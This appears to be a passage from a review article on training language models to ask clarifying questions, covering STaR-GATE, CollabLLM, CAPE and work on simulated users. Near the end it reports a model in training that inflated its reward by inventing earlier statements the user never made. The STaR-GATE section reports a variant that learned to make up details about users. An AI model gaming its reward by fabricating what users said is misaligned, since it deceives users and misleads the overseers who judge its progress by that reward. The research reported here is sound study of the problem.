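GPT-4 had similar faults. In Handa and colleagues' news study, one person complained that the chatbot kept asking the same question in the same way. Another said it missed much of their input, "as though it had its own 'agenda'". The transcripts supported both complaints, and Handa and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 relied too much on its assumptions about what users like. When GPT-4 wrote pairwise comparisons instead, it followed up too little. One participant expected it to compare their earlier choices with each other, which would have shown what they cared about most. These are individual comments, so they don't show how common the problems were.

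### Breadth or depth?

Every question either opens a new subject or goes further into an old one, and the better choice depends on the cases the predictor will handle. Asking a reader who likes tennis about music might help the predictor choose articles for them from general newspapers, but it won't help if all the articles come from a tennis magazine.

De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, point out that counting bits doesn't solve this problem. A recruiter could ask whether a candidate would relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea. Each answer can carry one bit, but only the first matters to the recruiter. Choudhury and colleagues' calculation avoids this by counting only information about a stated target. But De Lima and Yang focus on interviews where nobody can list all the targets beforehand, so the model has to judge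 what is worth pursuing. A recruiter who sticks to a checklist, for example, may never learn that the candidate once worked at NASA.

De Lima and Yang tested whether 11 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, make this judgment in the same way. They paired each of 142 short arguments, written by people about 71 controversial topics, with every topic. For each of the 10,082 pairs, they asked the model whether the argument was worth pursuing for someone who wanted to learn about that topic. The model's score was the probability it assigned to the answer "Yes".

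Most correlations between two models' scores were between 0.20 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement. Phi-4-mini, one of the smallest models, agreed even less with the others (0.09 to 0.22). The models did agree on obvious matches. For the topic of multi-party systems, every model gave a score of 0.84 or higher to the argument that such a system could make it harder to reach a majority. But for the topic of opposing collectivism, the largest Llama model gave the same argument 1.00 and all three Qwen models gave it almost 0. They disagreed about whether a loosely related remark was worth following up, a decision interviewers often face.

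De Lima and Yang then simulated interviews to see what these differences lead to. At each of 100 steps, the model scored seven arguments, four on the current topic and three on other topics, and the program pursued the one with the highest score. A simulated respondent agreed or disagreed with it at random. The models received no instruction to prefer breadth or depth. The table shows some of the results.

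| Model choosing what to pursue | Topics covered in 100 steps | Average steps before changing topic |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 23.4 | 3.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.2 | 2.83 |
| Random choice | 32.9 | 2.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.6 | 1.96 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 44.7 | 1.76 |

The broadest interviewer covered nearly twice as many topics as the narrowest, so the choice of model partly determines how broad an interview is, even when the prompt stays the same. Breadth also depends on how many arguments the program offers the model at a time. Qwen2.5 14B covered 48.2 topics when offered 13 arguments at a time and 35.4 when offered three.

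The simulation also helps explain repetition. De Lima and Yang looked at arguments that closely resembled one the respondent had already agreed with. Without the earlier exchanges on the topic, Qwen2.5 14B gave these near-repeats an average score of 0.82. With those exchanges and a statement that repeated information is worth less, it gave them 0.26. The 7-billion-parameter version didn't lower its scores. When the researchers removed the statement but kept the exchanges, the larger model's average rose to 0.89. So a model can still rate a point as worth asking about when the transcript shows it has been covered. It apparently needs an explicit instruction to score repeats lower, and has to be capable enough to follow it.

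This experiment used no actual questions or human respondents. Its simulated respondent agreed at random, so the experiment couldn't show when a person would get annoyed. The models are also small by current standards, and a leading model of late 2026 would probably avoid near-repeats more reliably. Leading models could still differ in how soon they change the subject, because there is no correct answer for them to learn.

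### Models that guess instead of asking

A more basic problem is that many models don't ask questions. Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* that models given incomplete requests tend to reply passively or ask only narrow questions. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) notes that clarifying questions remain rare in practice, despite several methods for training models to ask them.

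The usual way of training assistants may be partly responsible. Annotators compare two replies and pick the better one, and the model learns to produce replies like those they picked. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi suspect that this discourages questions because annotators see only the conversation so far. A pasta recipe looks more helpful than a question about allergies, because the question helps only after the user answers it. To fix this, they simulate the next turns before deciding which reply was better.

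### STaR-GATE

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, had a model practise asking questions on simulated users. They collected 550 everyday requests, such as which wine goes best with steak, and had GPT-4 write 110 short biographies. They divided both into two sets for training and one for testing, then paired every request with every biography in the same set. This made 25,500 pairs, 500 of them for testing. The training works like this:

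1. An oracle, GPT-4, reads a request and a biography and writes an ideal answer for that person.
2. A questioner, the small open-weight model Mistral 7B, sees only the request. It asks a simulated user up to three questions. Mixtral plays the user and knows the biography.
3. The questioner holds ten such conversations for each pair. The original Mistral 7B reads each one and calculates how probable it finds the oracle's answer. The program keeps the conversation that makes this answer most probable.
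4. The questioner reads that conversation and writes its own answer to the request.
5. The program fine-tunes a fresh copy of Mistral 7B on the questions from the best conversations and on the answers from step 4, but not on the simulated user's replies.
6. The fine-tuned copy becomes the questioner, and the process starts again with the other training set.

The score of a conversation s about a request t is log p(g | t, s), where g is the oracle's answer and p is the original model's probability.

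One biography describes Zara, an astrophysicist at a research station in the Andes. When she asks how to prepare for a job interview, the oracle advises her to check her internet connection, because someone so remote will probably have a video interview. Asking where she lives makes that advice more probable, so the question scores well. But the oracle's answer also mentions the mysterious letters Zara has been receiving, which have nothing to do with job interviews. A question that uncovered the letters would probably score well too. The method therefore rewards questions that uncover anything in the oracle's answer, even if it doesn't help the user.

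After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 72% of the test tasks, where 50% would mean no improvement. The trained model had also learned to write responses based on a conversation, so better questions can't explain all of the gain. To separate the two effects, Andukuri and colleagues had the original model write responses from the trained model's conversations. These responses won only 57% of the time after two rounds and 50% after three. They think the original model hadn't learned to use what the conversations revealed. If so, learning to use the user's answers mattered at least as much as learning to ask questions.

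Step 4 was essential. When Andukuri and colleagues fine-tuned the model on questions alone, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. When they used the oracle's answers instead of the model's own, it learned to invent details about users, because the oracle had access to facts that never came up in the conversation. That version ended at about 50%.

GPT-4 wrote the biographies and the ideal answers and judged the results, so the 72% reflects GPT-4's standard for a personalised answer. The method doesn't depend on such a strong oracle, though. With Llama 3 8B as questioner and simulated user, one round of training led to a 66% win rate when GPT-4 was the oracle and 65% when Llama 3 8B was. No people took part in these tests.

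### Reinforcement learning, and tests with people

STaR-GATE learns from only the best of ten conversations, but reinforcement learning can also learn from the bad ones. Pranav M R and colleagues had Qwen3-8B attempt each incomplete image request 32 times. They scored each attempt by the share of missing details it recovered, minus the average share for all 32. Suppose there were only four attempts, which recovered 40%, 60%, 60% and 80% of the details. The average is 60%, so training makes the questions in the last attempt more likely and those in the first less likely. Subtracting the average gives the model no credit for details it could have guessed every time.

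With simulated users who answered one question per missing detail, training raised the share of recovered details from 28% to 78%. When the models had to write the description without asking any questions, the trained one recovered 14% and the untrained one 15%, so the improvement came from the conversation and not from better guessing.

A preregistered study of 76 people by Pranav M R and colleagues is the best evidence so far that such training helps with real users. Each person wrote prompts to recreate six photographs, three with each version of the model, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15.

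| | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the conversation | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time per image (seconds) | 534 | 440 |
| Gain in similarity of the description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity of the image | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The last two rows show how much closer the questions brought the result to the target, on a scale where 1 means identical. The trained model roughly doubled both gains. It also saved time, although people had to read and write more. Its questions were about 21 words longer on average, and summaries of the conversations suggest that fewer were yes-or-no questions.

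The participants could see the target photograph throughout, so they knew the right answer. Someone who is still deciding what they want may benefit less. The experiment also compared a small model only with its own untrained version, so it doesn't show whether training would improve a much stronger model with a good prompt.

An earlier test involved more people but tells us less about questions. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to consider how each reply would affect the rest of the conversation. For every possible reply, a simulated user and the model continue the conversation for a few turns. The reward is the average, over these continuations, of

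task success − penalty for length + engagement

where another language model judges the engagement. A question can earn a high reward under this scheme even though it doesn't complete any of the task by itself.

Wu and colleagues had 201 crowd workers write documents with either CollabLLM or a model without this training. CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. But CollabLLM also offered suggestions, such as adding an anecdote, so the study can't show how much its questions contributed. In simulations, prompting the original model to be proactive helped a little, but the model sometimes asked unnecessary questions.

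Other work has been tested less with people. According to Pranav M R and colleagues, UserRL trains assistants on simulated users in tasks such as travel planning, and its preliminary study had only five participants. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards a model both for asking at the right time and for asking the right thing, and reports that this improved task success and shortened conversations.

In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) train a model to ask "funnel" questions, which usually start broad and then narrow. They take a complete user profile, generate questions that it answers, and remove the answers one at a time. They then train the model to reverse the process by asking for what is missing. This order is a sensible compromise between breadth and depth, and it would at least have delayed Mixtral's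 questions about food storage.

### Learning which preferences go together

All these methods train a language model to ask better questions. CAPE, the system in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026), instead chooses its questions without a language model. It is for new users and starts with no information about their preferences. For example, two people might ask how to treat back pain, but one who is a physical therapist would want clinical detail, while the other would want plain advice.

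CAPE has a list of 15 preferences for each task, such as a conversational tone or formal definitions. It first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences go together. It then asks a new user about five preferences, one at a time. After each answer, it updates its estimates for the whole list, including preferences it hasn't asked about, and chooses the next question by how uncertain or informative the answer would be. In CAPE's simplest form, the estimate for each preference is a weighted sum of the answers so far. Finally, GPT-4.1 uses the estimated profile to write a response.

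In one example, CAPE asks two users whether they want a conversational tone. The first strongly does, so CAPE asks them about humour, while the second strongly doesn't, so it asks them about formal definitions. After five questions, CAPE has found all three of each user's main preferences. A language model trained by reinforcement learning asks both users the same five questions and finds one of the first user's main preferences and none of the second's.

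Bose and colleagues compared CAPE with four alternatives in four subject areas. In the table, a generic response scores 0 and a response based on the user's full profile scores 100.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to ask | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| CollabLLM | 20.3 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 20.0 | 22.9 |
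| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Average preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

The paper's abstract highlights CAPE's 12-point lead over reinforcement learning. But a system that asks nothing and assumes everyone has average preferences also beat reinforcement learning in three of the four areas. Compared with that system, CAPE's five questions added only about five points. As in the studies of long interviews, how useful the questions appear depends heavily on the baseline.

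Much of the improvement over average preferences also came from knowing how preferences correlate, and less from choosing the questions well. Choosing carefully saved about one question. With five questions, CAPE closed 24% of the remaining gap when it chose them and 21% when they were random.

Reinforcement learning is harder than CAPE's training method. There are 360,360 possible sequences of five different questions chosen from 15, and the model gets only one score at the end of each conversation, so it's hard to identify which question helped. In mathematics, the model ended up asking everyone the same sequence. CAPE learns from every entry in every profile, and 15 preferences form only 105 pairs. However, changing the questions in response to answers isn't enough by itself. CollabLLM did this more often than CAPE in mathematics, but its questions were too general to reveal the specific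 preferences in the profile.

The low scores of CollabLLM and the prompted model are only weak evidence against asking questions in ordinary language. Both used a small model and, unlike the other three methods, neither had learned from other users' profiles. But stronger models also have trouble with this task. The profiles come from *PrefDisco* (2025), which tested 21 leading models of the time. Bose and colleagues report that in 29% of that test's attempts to elicit preferences, the final response suited the user less well than a generic one.

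CAPE's main limitation is that language models wrote those profiles, so it may have learned which preferences go together in profiles written by GPT-4.1, Gemini and Claude. Bose and colleagues cite a human evaluation that found the preferences and simulated answers realistic, but they didn't test CAPE with people. People's preferences may go together less predictably, in which case one answer would reveal less about the others. CAPE also can't discover a preference that isn't on its list.

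### Can simulated users stand in for people?

Training a questioner takes thousands of conversations, far more than most researchers could pay people to take part in, so they simulate the users instead. The results therefore depend on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones.

Li and colleagues' tests on simulated users showed fairly well which methods would work on people for articles and emails, but not for the ethics of stealing bread. GPT-4 played the users, working from a different kind of description in each domain. For articles, it had a short biography, such as that of a junior surgeon who runs marathons. For the moral question, it followed a moral theory, such as Kant's or utilitarianism. For email addresses, it had an exact rule for which ones were valid.

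The agreement makes sense for articles, since a surgeon who runs marathons probably does want to read about running. It is more surprising for emails, where participants had vague intuitions instead of an exact rule. On the moral question, few people follow a single theory, and Li and colleagues suggest that one short description can't capture the subtleties. Even where the results agreed, they agreed only on which of a handful of methods worked better. That is some reason to use simulated users to choose between two interviewers, but it doesn't show that simulated users answer like any particular person.

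A questioner can also overfit to the simulated user it trained with. Andukuri and colleagues' model won 72% of the time when Mixtral played the user, but at most 65% with Mistral 7B and 62% with Gemma 7B. Those two models may be worse at role-playing. Still, if switching to another language model lowers the win rate that much, switching to people could lower it further.

Pranav M R and colleagues measured the same kind of similarity with simulated users and with people. Their trained model's advantage was between 0.040 and 0.195 with simulated users, depending on the comparison, and between 0.014 and 0.034 with people. The researchers had deliberately removed details from the simulated requests, while people wrote their own, with a median of 74 words, and so left less for the questions to recover. This probably explains part of the drop.

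Bose and colleagues found that when they let the simulated user elaborate on its answers, the model in training began to make up earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them. This raised the model's reward without it having to find out what the user wanted. A real person would probably have objected, so the researchers switched to a simulated user that gave only minimal answers.

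Simulated users are also too patient. Pranav M R and colleagues tried to correct this by training one version of their model with simulated users who stopped answering at random. It did no better than the other version, even when the test users were impatient too. Real people didn't stop at random. They answered fewer questions from the better interviewer, possibly because they felt they had already told it what mattered. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that future simulated users should keep answering while they still have something important to say and lose patience when the questions stop being useful. Training with such users would penalize a model for staying on a topic after several "no" answers.
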